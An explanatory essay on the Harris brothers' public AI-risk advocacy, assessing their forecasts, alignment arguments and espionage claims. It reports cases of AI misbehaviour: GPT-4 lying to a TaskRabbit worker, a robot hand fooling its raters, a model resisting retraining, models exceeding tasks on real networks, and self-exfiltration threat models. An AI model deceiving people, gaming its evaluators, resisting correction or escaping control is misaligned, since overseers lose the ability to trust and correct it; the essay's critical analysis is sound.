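# Jeremie and Edouard Harris's public advocacy on AI risk, including their Joe Rogan appearances

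## Who the Harris brothers are and how they reach the public

Jeremie and Edouard Harris are Canadian brothers who founded Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI and national security. Jeremie is its chief executive and Edouard is its chief technology officer. General audiences know them mainly from two long conversations on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, one of the most popular podcasts in the world. They argued on episodes #2156 (May 2024) and #2311 (April 2025) that advanced AI may escape human control and that China is stealing from the American laboratories that build it.

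Each conversation came soon after Gladstone published a report. The first report was an action plan for how the US government could head off catastrophic AI risks. The State Department commissioned it in November 2022, under a contract that *Time* magazine put at $250,000, and Gladstone published it in March 2024 with a disclaimer that its views were not the department's. The second, "America's Superintelligence Project", came out in April 2025 and deals with protecting a national AI effort from spies and saboteurs.

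### From physics to Washington

Both brothers trained as physicists. Jeremie did graduate work on the foundations of quantum mechanics, which he told Rogan had been a mistake, though his complaint was more about academic life than about physics. According to Speak's *#2311*, an automatic transcript, his supervisor once had him ghostwrite emails to a better-known scientist so that the supervisor would appear to be running the collaboration. Edouard added that Jeremie dropped out to start a company, and that both of them needed a few years to unlearn what academia had taught them.

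Their start-up, SharpestMinds, paired people looking for data science jobs with mentors working in the field. It went through Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that gives young companies money and advice, when Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was its president.

The brothers say that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, ended that career. A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous quantity of text, and training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without paying for the training, which is why the brothers later talked so much about theft. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but more than a hundred times as many weights, 175 billion in all. It could pick up a task such as translation from a handful of examples in the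 user's request, which GPT-2 did badly or not at all.

Researchers at OpenAI had found earlier that year that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it grow together. Making models more capable by increasing all three is called scaling. If it keeps working, anyone who can pay for enough chips can build more capable models without a new scientific idea. The brothers say this made them leave SharpestMinds and start briefing the US government. But the curve tracks prediction error, and nobody can use it to predict which abilities will appear at what size, which limits how well it supports the brothers' forecasts.

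### Human-level AI and superintelligence

About fourteen minutes into the 2025 episode, Rogan asked what separates human-level AI from superintelligence. Edouard answered that human-level AI is as smart as a smart person at everything a person can do on a computer, including writing software, trading stocks, and emailing people and paying them to do things. He defined superintelligence as AI far smarter than the smartest human, and said the gap was roughly like the one between an adult and a toddler.

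Soon afterwards the brothers discussed the same subjects with Nathan Labenz in *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, his podcast for people who follow AI closely. Edouard said that even AI with human-level skill could behave like something of a different kind, because it might think ten or a hundred times faster than a person and a data centre could run it at larger scale.

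Jeremie preferred to define superintelligence by how it comes about. He reasoned that a system better than every human at everything must also be better at AI research, so it is almost by definition the product of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster over weeks or years. This inference is weaker than he suggested, because his definition guarantees only that such a system could speed up AI research once it existed. People could still have done most of the work of building it, and progress could have been slow.

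The brothers also differ in emphasis on what superintelligence would be worth to a country. Edouard doubted that it would give a country much advantage under present conditions, because something that much smarter than its owners would pursue its own ends. Jeremie called it the decisive source of strategic advantage, but granted that control was an open question. Listeners who hear only Edouard's answer come away with quite a different idea of what the brothers believe from those who hear only Jeremie's.

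### The record of appearances

Before he appeared as a guest on other shows, Jeremie hosted the podcast of Towards Data Science, an online publication for people who work with data, where he interviewed AI researchers until 2022. He then moved to a news show. Last Week in AI (2024) lists him and Andrey Kurenkov, a machine-learning researcher, as the hosts of episode 172, dated 1 July 2024. A guest, Gavin Purcell, co-hosted in Jeremie's place on Last Week in AI (2025), recorded on 31 October of that year. Jeremie and Kurenkov are again the named hosts of episode 256 of Last Week in AI (2026), which they recorded on 3 September.

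| Date | Programme | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2022 | Towards Data Science podcast | Jeremie as host |
| By July 2024, and still in September 2026 | Last Week in AI | Jeremie as co-host |
| May 2024 | *The Joe Rogan Experience* #2156 | Both brothers as guests |
| April 2025 | *The Joe Rogan Experience* #2311 | Both brothers as guests |
| Spring 2025 | The Cognitive Revolution | Both brothers as guests |

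The news show is only roughly weekly. Its episode notes list five recording dates between 11 July and 3 September 2026, eight to eighteen days apart, with running times from an hour and a quarter to just under two hours (Last Week in AI, 2026). The hosts work through a list of stories under fixed headings: new tools, business, open-source projects, policy and safety, research, and synthetic media. A typical story gets five or ten minutes, but the time spent on each heading varies with the news. In episode 254, recorded on 9 August after AI systems from several developers had taken unauthorised actions on real computer networks, policy and safety filled about 74 of 118 minutes, and one story about OpenAI's agents took nearly half an hour.

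This format lets Jeremie connect his general worries to particular events soon after the documents come out. Listeners and a co-host with a technical background can also correct him, and in episode 254 the hosts spent eleven minutes on listener comments. Labenz, who says he listens to nearly every episode, praised the show's technical depth and Jeremie's balance of enthusiasm and concern, and he uses it to decide which stories to study further. But the show assumes its audience already follows the subject, and it dates quickly. The hosts recorded episode 256 just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and had to leave the model for the next episode.

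Few other programmes would give two guests as much time as Rogan's does to build an argument from the beginning for people who have never heard it. He opened episode #2311 by asking how close the AI doomsday clock was to midnight, and Jeremie steered the question towards a measurement, by the evaluation group METR, of how long a task AI systems can complete. Rogan then asked about quantum computing, and the conversation spent about nine minutes on academic credit-grabbing, television producers and jiu-jitsu before returning to the subject. Such digressions help the brothers, because listeners get to know them before having to judge what they say. Labenz had once booked the brothers himself but lost the date to Rogan.

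A conversation like this has no one in a position to object. When Rogan returned to quantum computers, Jeremie said that they could solve in seconds certain problems that would take an ordinary machine the lifetime of the universe, which is a fair summary of the theory. He then gave the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of stops, as a classic example of a problem they help with. As far as computer scientists know, quantum machines offer only a modest speed-up there. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion that human-level AI would arrive without quantum computing. But Jeremie had studied quantum mechanics, and his mistake still went unremarked. Rogan was no better placed to catch an error about Chinese espionage or what happens inside AI labs.

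### Access and money

Much of what the brothers tell audiences is based on private conversations. *Time* reported that the 2024 action plan drew on conversations with more than 200 people in government and the AI industry. For the 2025 superintelligence report, according to Labenz, the brothers spent time at data centres and elsewhere with veteran intelligence officials, special operators and technical experts. Jeremie said on Rogan's show that he expected human-level AI in 2027 or 2028 partly because people inside the laboratories were looking at those dates, though he added that they were not confident. He told Labenz that people at the State Department and in the intelligence agencies who had dealt with China at first hand found it extremely clear that no deal was possible under current circumstances.

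The brothers' access is useful because published papers seldom describe how laboratories guard their models or how foreign intelligence services go after them. Asking two hundred people about this reveals more than reading press releases. But listeners cannot tell how the brothers chose whom to talk to, or how many of those people disagreed. Officials who spend their careers countering Chinese operations see the worst of the relationship with China, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks. Labenz heard the brothers' case at length and called their access unique, but still favoured trying to rebuild trust with China.

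In 2024 the brothers said that they had taken no money from donors or venture investors. Their statement responds to a common suspicion in Washington, where critics have complained that philanthropists worried about AI catastrophe pay for much of the advice that politicians receive on it. It does not address the conflict of interest created by Gladstone's customers. Besides its State Department contract, Gladstone sells to the Defense Department, and a company in that position does better when officials regard AI as a security threat. Every consultancy has a conflict of this kind, and it does not prove the brothers' claims wrong.

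Gladstone is also connected to the podcast, which carries advertising from firms such as Box and Notion and lists a Gladstone address among its contacts. In the summer of 2026, Jeremie and Kurenkov discussed OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships, and later a court ruling that the Trump administration had illegally blacklisted Anthropic, in a dispute that involved the Pentagon. Listeners had reason to consider who Gladstone's customers are when judging those discussions.

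### Testing the insiders' testimony

The brothers' most striking sources are unnamed people inside the AI laboratories. They say one of these people urged them to be "more ambitious". This suggests that someone close to the work thought they were holding back, which counts against the suspicion that consultants who warn of catastrophe are exaggerating. The remark is weak evidence on its own because it is one person's opinion at second hand, and an employee who thinks the industry reckless is more likely than a contented one to seek out the brothers. Similar statements from people in similar jobs, made under their own names, would strengthen it.

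Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team charged with controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024, the same month the brothers first spoke with Rogan. He wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. He then joined Anthropic, a competitor, to continue the same research. His case supports the brothers' account of how one laboratory set its priorities, but it gives less support to the idea that insiders want the work to stop.

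On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven from OpenAI and two with ties to Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The risks they listed included loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They also wrote that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking up. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. People in those jobs had money and careers to lose, which is a reasonable explanation for the brothers' reliance on anonymous sources.

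In episode 253, recorded on 29 July 2026, Last Week in AI covered a letter in which OpenAI and Anthropic staff asked the US government to help pace AI progress. Over the next five weeks, the hosts also discussed what the companies themselves had done. After one of its AI systems hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in a major training run while it tightened its security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and 100 other companies then called for action to defend against rogue AI. Corporate statements are weaker evidence of what employees believe than the staff letter, since a company may have commercial or political reasons for making them.

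Outsiders cannot confirm the "more ambitious" remark, and the events of 2026 concern models that did not exist when the brothers first appeared on Rogan's show. But the broader claim, that there is serious alarm inside the leading laboratories and the public hears only part of it, had support from named people within weeks of that appearance and has more now. Employees are well placed to report how their company sets priorities and how its unreleased models behave in tests. They can only forecast whether a future system will escape human control, as everyone else does, so the brothers need an argument for that claim as well as employees' testimony.

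## Why they say advanced AI may escape human control

The brothers argue that scaling will soon produce AI that matches people at computer work, and that such AI can take over AI research, leading to superintelligence. They say nobody can reliably give a system the goal its developers intended, and almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. They conclude that people could lose control of it. The evidence for the claim about scaling is much stronger than the evidence for the later claims.

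### Month-long tasks by 2027

According to Speak, Jeremie began the 2025 conversation by telling Rogan that AI systems succeeded half the time at AI research tasks that take a person an hour. He said the length of tasks they could complete at that success rate was doubling about every four months, and extrapolated that it would reach a month by 2027.

METR calls this length the 50% time horizon, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on each task six times, fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Its chance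 of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Going from one hour to a working month of about 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, starting in March 2025, that would take about 30 months, until late summer 2027. But in its original paper, published that March, METR put the doubling time since 2019 at seven months. At that rate, the same growth would take about 52 months, until mid-2029. Jeremie used the pace of the newest models and did not mention the slower one.

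In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lowered their estimates of how long the time horizon, the length of task AI can finish, takes to double. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put it at between 4 and 4.5 months, down from 5.5. By then METR's tasks were becoming too short for the best models, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the main figures, which he credits to The Information: GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. About two more doublings would take it from 40 hours to 167, roughly a working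 month.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, March 2025 | 7 months | Mid-2029 |
| One hour, March 2025 | 4 months | Late summer 2027 |
| About 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | Spring 2027 |

One statistical objection is that multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This was a good reason to distrust the extrapolation in 2025, when models had only just moved beyond the easy range. Their horizons have kept doubling since then, on longer tasks, so the objection is weaker now.

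METR's choice of tasks is a bigger problem for the brothers' argument. Edouard gave ordering a meal and booking a flight as examples of short tasks, but METR's tasks have mainly been in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score the answers. The human completion times come from people new to the project, who take longer than an experienced employee would. Edouard's definition of human-level AI covers everything a person can do on a computer, and much of that work has no predefined correct answer.

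METR's November update included some work of this kind, and the models did worse at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong, of the research group Epoch AI, tried six models on the group's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the group's standard for employees.

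The brothers also relayed a bet by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, on AI and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. Listeners who dismissed such talk as salesmanship underestimated the pace of progress. But mathematicians and software can check a proof line by line, so one would expect AI to do best in fields like mathematics. Jeremie's forecast about month-long tasks is on track, at least for software. Human-level AI in 2027 or 2028 is a larger claim, and the weak results on judgement leave it uncertain.

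### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The second step in the brothers' argument is an intelligence explosion. AI that can do all computer work can also do AI research, or at least the part done by writing and running software. Jeremie told Rogan he expected superintelligence "very quickly" after human-level AI.

The usual objection is that research has bottlenecks. If AI did 80% of a researcher's work instantly and the other 20% took as long as before, research would go only five times faster. The remaining work includes judging which experiments to run, where models are still weak, and waiting for the experiments, which need chips. The brothers made part of this objection themselves later in the 2025 episode, explaining that each further step in capability takes about ten times the computing power, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC cannot make chips fast enough, and that companies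 were running short of sites with enough electricity. Automated researchers would face the same shortages. They might find methods that need less computing power, but such discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out.

In 2025 people argued about this mostly from theory. The limited evidence now available supports the brothers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take the estimate largely on trust.

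A small experiment gives this some support. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, this was a pilot on a single task with a clear score, and few tasks in a laboratory's research programme are like that.

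The AI Futures Project changed its forecast because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had warned in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would amount to full automation of coding, and they had begun to use measured speed-ups instead. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. This forecast is close to what Jeremie told Rogan eighteen months earlier. It builds on METR's estimate, so it does not independently confirm that estimate.

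Doubling the speed of research also falls short of an intelligence explosion. Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to more than offset the added difficulty of the next one, and nobody has measured whether it does. The brothers' second premise is more plausible than it was when they went on the show, but any estimate of how quickly superintelligence would follow is still a guess.

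### Giving a system the goal people intended

Two experiments illustrate the next premise. In the first, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still play well, but it had learned to move right, which in training had earned the same reward as fetching the coin.

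*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper, suggests that the coin had little influence on the agent's behavior. It reports that a standard agent, trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59% of test levels, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The second experiment involved a simulated robot hand, trained with a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one in which the system did better. Another model learned to predict their choices, and the system trained to score well on those predictions. When the task was to grasp an object, the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object. The viewers could not judge depth on a flat screen,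 so they rewarded the hand for only appearing to hold the object.

The coin game's reward was correct, but the agent failed because its training levels were too alike. The hand failed because the people judging it rewarded the wrong thing. Both problems have simple remedies. OpenAI added visual cues that helped the hand's viewers judge depth. Di Langosco and colleagues found that the more often they moved the coin in training, the more reliably the agent went for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication that scattered the coin over only the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find it anywhere.

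A critic can fairly say that these are engineering faults in toy systems and that engineers fixed them. Today's language models also interpret what people mean far better than an agent trained on only one game. The brothers' best reply is that the engineers could see what had gone wrong. Engineers have to realise that the coin's position matters before they can vary it, and nobody can list everything that stays the same during the training of a general-purpose system. The hand is the more worrying precedent for superintelligence, because it exploited a weakness in the people judging it. In 2025 the brothers described a current version of this problem at OpenAI, whose models write out their reasoning before they answer. The company had avoided training that reasoning to look good, for fear that it would become persuasive instead of honest.

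These experiments show that a capable system can end up with a goal nobody chose, but they can't show how often this will happen in much larger systems trained in other ways.

### Three stories about language models

The brothers' other examples from 2024 fit their argument less closely. The best known concerns GPT-4, which got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI reported the exchange in 2023, and GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. But testers from the group that later became METR had pointed it to TaskRabbit, provided the account and carried out its instructions in the browser, because it couldn't use one. They also prompted it to reason aloud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot.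 So GPT-4 could deceive someone to finish a task that people had set it and helped it with, but it did not set out on its own to hire anyone.

The evidence for "rant mode" is weaker. The brothers said that when a user told GPT-4 to repeat one word over and over, it would eventually stop and write about its own suffering, and that a laboratory treated reducing such output as routine engineering. They heard this from an unnamed insider. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a related experiment in which ChatGPT stopped repeating a word and reproduced passages of its training data. That data includes a lot of human writing about misery. A model that starts producing such text is malfunctioning, but the text is poor evidence that it suffers or wants anything.

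In the third story, the brothers said that Claude 2 had noticed someone was testing its recall. This did happen, but with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. A tester had hidden a sentence about pizza toppings in a long collection of unrelated documents and asked the model about it. The model found the sentence and added that somebody might have inserted it as a joke or to test whether it was paying attention. The sentence was so out of place that the remark required no self-awareness. Still, a model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave better in the test, which would make safety testing less informative.

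Some cases are now better documented than any of these. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs of a British government test, affecting real people and organisations.

### Why almost any goal favours power

The brothers argue that a system with a mistaken goal could become dangerous through power seeking, also called instrumental convergence, because very different goals favour the same intermediate steps. They gave Rogan the example of an AI told to make a lot of money. It would do better with more computing power and more control over its surroundings, and it would fail if someone switched it off or changed its goal. They compared the outcome to a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, in which an amateur can predict the loss but not the moves.

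Some mathematics supports this. Suppose a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the best one for its goal, there is a 90% chance that staying on is the better choice. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021, and Edouard published simulations of power seeking in 2022.

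The argument's weak point is its assumption about how likely each goal is. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2024 that developers do not draw goals at random. Training favours some kinds of behaviour over others, so counting the possible goals reveals little about which one a real system will have. Turner has also cautioned against applying the theorem to trained systems, because it concerns agents that choose perfectly. The premise, as the brothers put it to Rogan, is that more resources never make a system less likely to reach its goal. That is nearly impossible to deny, but it doesn't follow that a system will make the effort to seize resources, especially if its training has penalised doing so.

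The brothers can reply without counting goals. Companies want agents that finish long tasks, and training for this rewards persistence and getting past obstacles, which can include people trying to correct the system. In 2025 the brothers also cited Anthropic research in which a model resisted retraining that would have changed its goals. This evidence is stronger than the theorem because it comes from actual trained systems. It makes power seeking a realistic danger, though well short of the near-certainty that the Carlsen comparison implies.

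### How likely is loss of control?

In 2025, according to Metacast's automatic transcript, one of the brothers told Rogan that there was no conclusive evidence either way on whether people could control a superintelligent system, and that this left the odds at "about 50-50". The estimate assumes that somebody builds such a system, so it is not a forecast of catastrophe. The reasoning is strange, because a lack of conclusive evidence doesn't make two outcomes equally likely, and moments earlier the same speaker had said that all the evidence so far suggested control would be hard. The figure is best taken as an admission that they don't know, and their case for precautions would hardly change if it were 10%.

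The Harris brothers were more hopeful at the end of the episode than its reputation suggests. They doubted that a superintelligence would escape a laboratory without warning, because an AI that tried to copy itself onto outside servers would have to get many steps right, and one mistake could alert people in time to learn from it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps in a row only 37% of the time. The brothers also thought it reasonable, if precarious, for laboratories to use each generation of AI to help control the next, but this takes time, and competition between companies and countries leaves little of it.

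The protection that comes from AI systems' mistakes will not last, either. If the same system gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes all hundred steps 90% of the time. Limited capability is also central to a review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

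Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. METR had much fuller access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which covers the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

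## What they say about spying on AI laboratories

The brothers also doubt that whoever builds an advanced AI system can keep it to themselves, although their warnings about control assume this. They say that China takes what American laboratories build soon after it is built, so an American lead gives no extra time for safety work.

### From one attempt to every laboratory

In May 2024 the brothers told Rogan that a state had tried at least once to get the weights of a leading model. They also repeated a joke from staff at one laboratory, who called it an adversary's top AI lab because spies were probably taking everything. A month later Edouard went further, telling The Washington Times (2024) that American work was "being stolen on a routine basis". In April 2025 the brothers wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) that all the leading American laboratories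 were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). On Rogan's show that month, according to Speak, Jeremie left out the "almost" and said that, judging by everything the brothers had seen, there was "not a single lab right now that isn't being spied on successfully".

Their account of the earlier investigation also changed. By 2025 they had written that insiders told them, before March 2024, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They had told Rogan only about an attempt, possibly to protect a source.

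In their talks, the Harrises don't clearly separate three claims: that Chinese spies try to get into the laboratories, that they sometimes succeed, and that they have compromised every leading laboratory. An attempt is easy to demonstrate, because a company can publish the fraudulent emails its staff received. Demonstrating a success takes server logs, a court case, or stolen files in somebody else's hands. Showing that every leading laboratory has been compromised would take that sort of proof for each one. It would also require specifying what was lost, because an employee who describes a training trick to the wrong person gives away much less than a thief gets by copying a model's weights.

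Harris and Harris rely heavily on the judgement of one former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence to support the universal claim. They themselves think the United States should assume that China already knows every algorithmic secret American laboratories have and has passed these on to Chinese companies, though they say they have no specific information about which ones. That is a sensible assumption for someone designing defences, because wrongly trusting a laboratory could do enormous harm, but it is not a finding, and Rogan's audience could not tell that it began as an assumption.

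The brothers are more convincing when they criticise the laboratories' reasons for feeling safe. Edouard told The Washington Times about a security official who saw no sign of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's own. That reasoning was poor, since a competent thief would avoid releasing an obvious copy. But the brothers' reply also makes their claim hard to disprove. If weak Chinese models are not evidence against theft, strong ones cannot be much evidence for it, particularly when Chinese engineers could have built them unaided.

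### How they researched the 2025 report

The brothers spent twelve months on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, from laboratory researchers to constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators, who looked for ways in. They published a version with many passages blacked out. They said the full text had circulated inside the White House, Perrigo reported in *Time* (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*).

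Much of what they found concerns sabotage. One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a vital component of the data centre, which was worth about $2 billion including its equipment. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Another of their sources said cheap additions to the site would block the simplest versions of the attack.

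The most specific evidence about theft came from a former OpenAI researcher. He described one flaw that gave users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy weights off its servers unnoticed. He said that staff had reported the flaws and that managers left them open for months. OpenAI told Perrigo that it was unclear what the claims referred to and that they seemed outdated. Even if the researcher was right in every detail, his account shows only that someone could have stolen the weights. Harris and Harris reason that if they had heard about the flaws, Chinese intelligence probably had too. That is plausible, but Chinese intelligence could have known about the flaws without using them.

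They told Perrigo about one actual theft, in which attackers took intellectual property from a top American technology company's data centre. The account includes no company name, date or description of what the attackers took, so outsiders cannot check it. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo there was reason for concern because criminal gangs had already broken into the chip designer Nvidia, and China's intelligence services are far more capable than such gangs.

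RAND, a research organisation, reached a similar view of the laboratories' defences using a different method. Its 2024 study of how to secure model weights listed 38 kinds of attack and set out five levels of protection, the highest of which should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. A security expert who works with the laboratories told the brothers that the next generation of models might already need the fourth level, and that reaching it would take at least 18 months to two years. The fifth would almost certainly require new buildings. The RAND study makes it believable that a determined state could steal a leading model, but it examined what attackers can do and did not establish that China had stolen from any particular laboratory.

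Later writers have treated the brothers' findings as evidence in their own right. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, compares the laboratories' security to Swiss cheese and draws on Gladstone's report for the details. Such repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is, because every mention is based on the same interviews.

### Staff under pressure from Beijing

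Jeremie told Rogan that "double digit percentages" of employees at America's top laboratories are Chinese nationals or have ties to the Chinese mainland. The only support Harris and Harris quote for such a figure comes from a senior researcher at one laboratory, who said that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and that a "pretty high portion" of staff were Chinese nationals. The laboratories do not publish their employees' nationalities.

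The closest public data make the figure plausible. MacroPolo, an American think tank, looked at where researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 earned their first degrees. Among the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had studied in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and many of these people worked at universities. Jeremie's category is also very broad, since an American citizen with an aunt in Shanghai has ties to the mainland. The percentage gives some idea of how many people Beijing might try to pressure, but it doesn't measure how many have passed anything to Beijing.

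To illustrate the pressure on Chinese students, the brothers told a story about a power cut in Berkeley, California. They quote a former national security executive, who says that a dormitory lost power and most of the campus lost its internet connection. According to the executive, the student in charge of the dormitory then told counterintelligence staff that the Chinese students were panicking because they had to check in at set times. If they missed a check-in, a mother's insulin might not arrive or a brother might not get permission to travel.

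The power cut is plausible, because the local utility shut off electricity to the Berkeley campus in October 2019 to prevent wildfires. The rest of the story passed through at least three people before it reached Rogan, and it gained details along the way. Jeremie told him the students had to report everything they had seen and heard to something like a party handler, but the executive, as quoted, mentioned only a timed check-in. Rogan then applied the story to the laboratories, calling it "bananas" that Chinese nationals worked there when they had to check in with the party. The brothers went on to discuss the legal limits on monitoring and hiring, and neither pointed out that the story was about students in a dormitory.

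There is better evidence that Beijing uses families as leverage. In 2024 Amnesty International published interviews with 32 students from mainland China and Hong Kong at universities in Europe and North America. Some said officials had threatened or questioned their relatives at home after they took part in protests abroad. This supports Jeremie's remark to Rogan, moments after the Berkeley story, that nobody suffers more from this coercion than Chinese people living abroad, whose contributions to American AI he called amazing. But the officials in Amnesty's cases wanted to silence critics, and the interviews do not show that officials routinely use the same methods to extract secrets from AI researchers. The brothers' evidence for that claim comes from unnamed former intelligence and defence officials.

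One objection to acting on such suspicions is that it is unjust to treat people as potential spies because of where they were born or who their relatives are. Nationality also seems a poor test. Several of the brothers' own sources told them that Chinese intelligence targets people by ethnicity, including American citizens, so a laboratory that screened by passport would miss some targets and insult many innocent colleagues.

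Suspicion of scientists of Chinese descent may also lead them to leave the country and take their knowledge with them. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics. Several of those cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and reported in 2023 that fear and anxiety were leading many to consider leaving the country. The United States lost expertise this way in 1955, when it deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who went on to lead China's missile programme.

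The Harrises acknowledge a trade-off between security and talent, and say that Chinese researchers will continue to help America compete. This position is more careful than a listener would gather from the Rogan episode. Nathan Labenz, introducing the brothers on The Cognitive Revolution, gave the damage to American values as one of his reasons for opposing any secret national project.

### Grid parts and Taiwanese chips

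The brothers also worry about hardware. Jeremie told Rogan that nearly all the substations feeding the American grid contain Chinese components and that China was known to have planted back doors, or hidden means of access, in some of them. Harris and Harris link to a Christian Broadcasting Network story as their source for the back doors. The best-known public case is a Chinese transformer that federal officials seized in 2019 and sent to a government laboratory, but the government has never published what it found. The United States does depend on these parts, and China could exploit that merely by delivering replacements late. However, a compromised transformer would let somebody cut a data centre's power but not read a model's weights.

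Chips are a more direct route for spies. The brothers point to a small controller that monitors a server's health and keeps running when the server is off, which gives it unusual access to the machine. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70% of the world's supply of these controllers. Another Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the processors that train leading models. Jeremie told Rogan that someone who broke into the right network at TSMC could tamper with the chips' built-in software.

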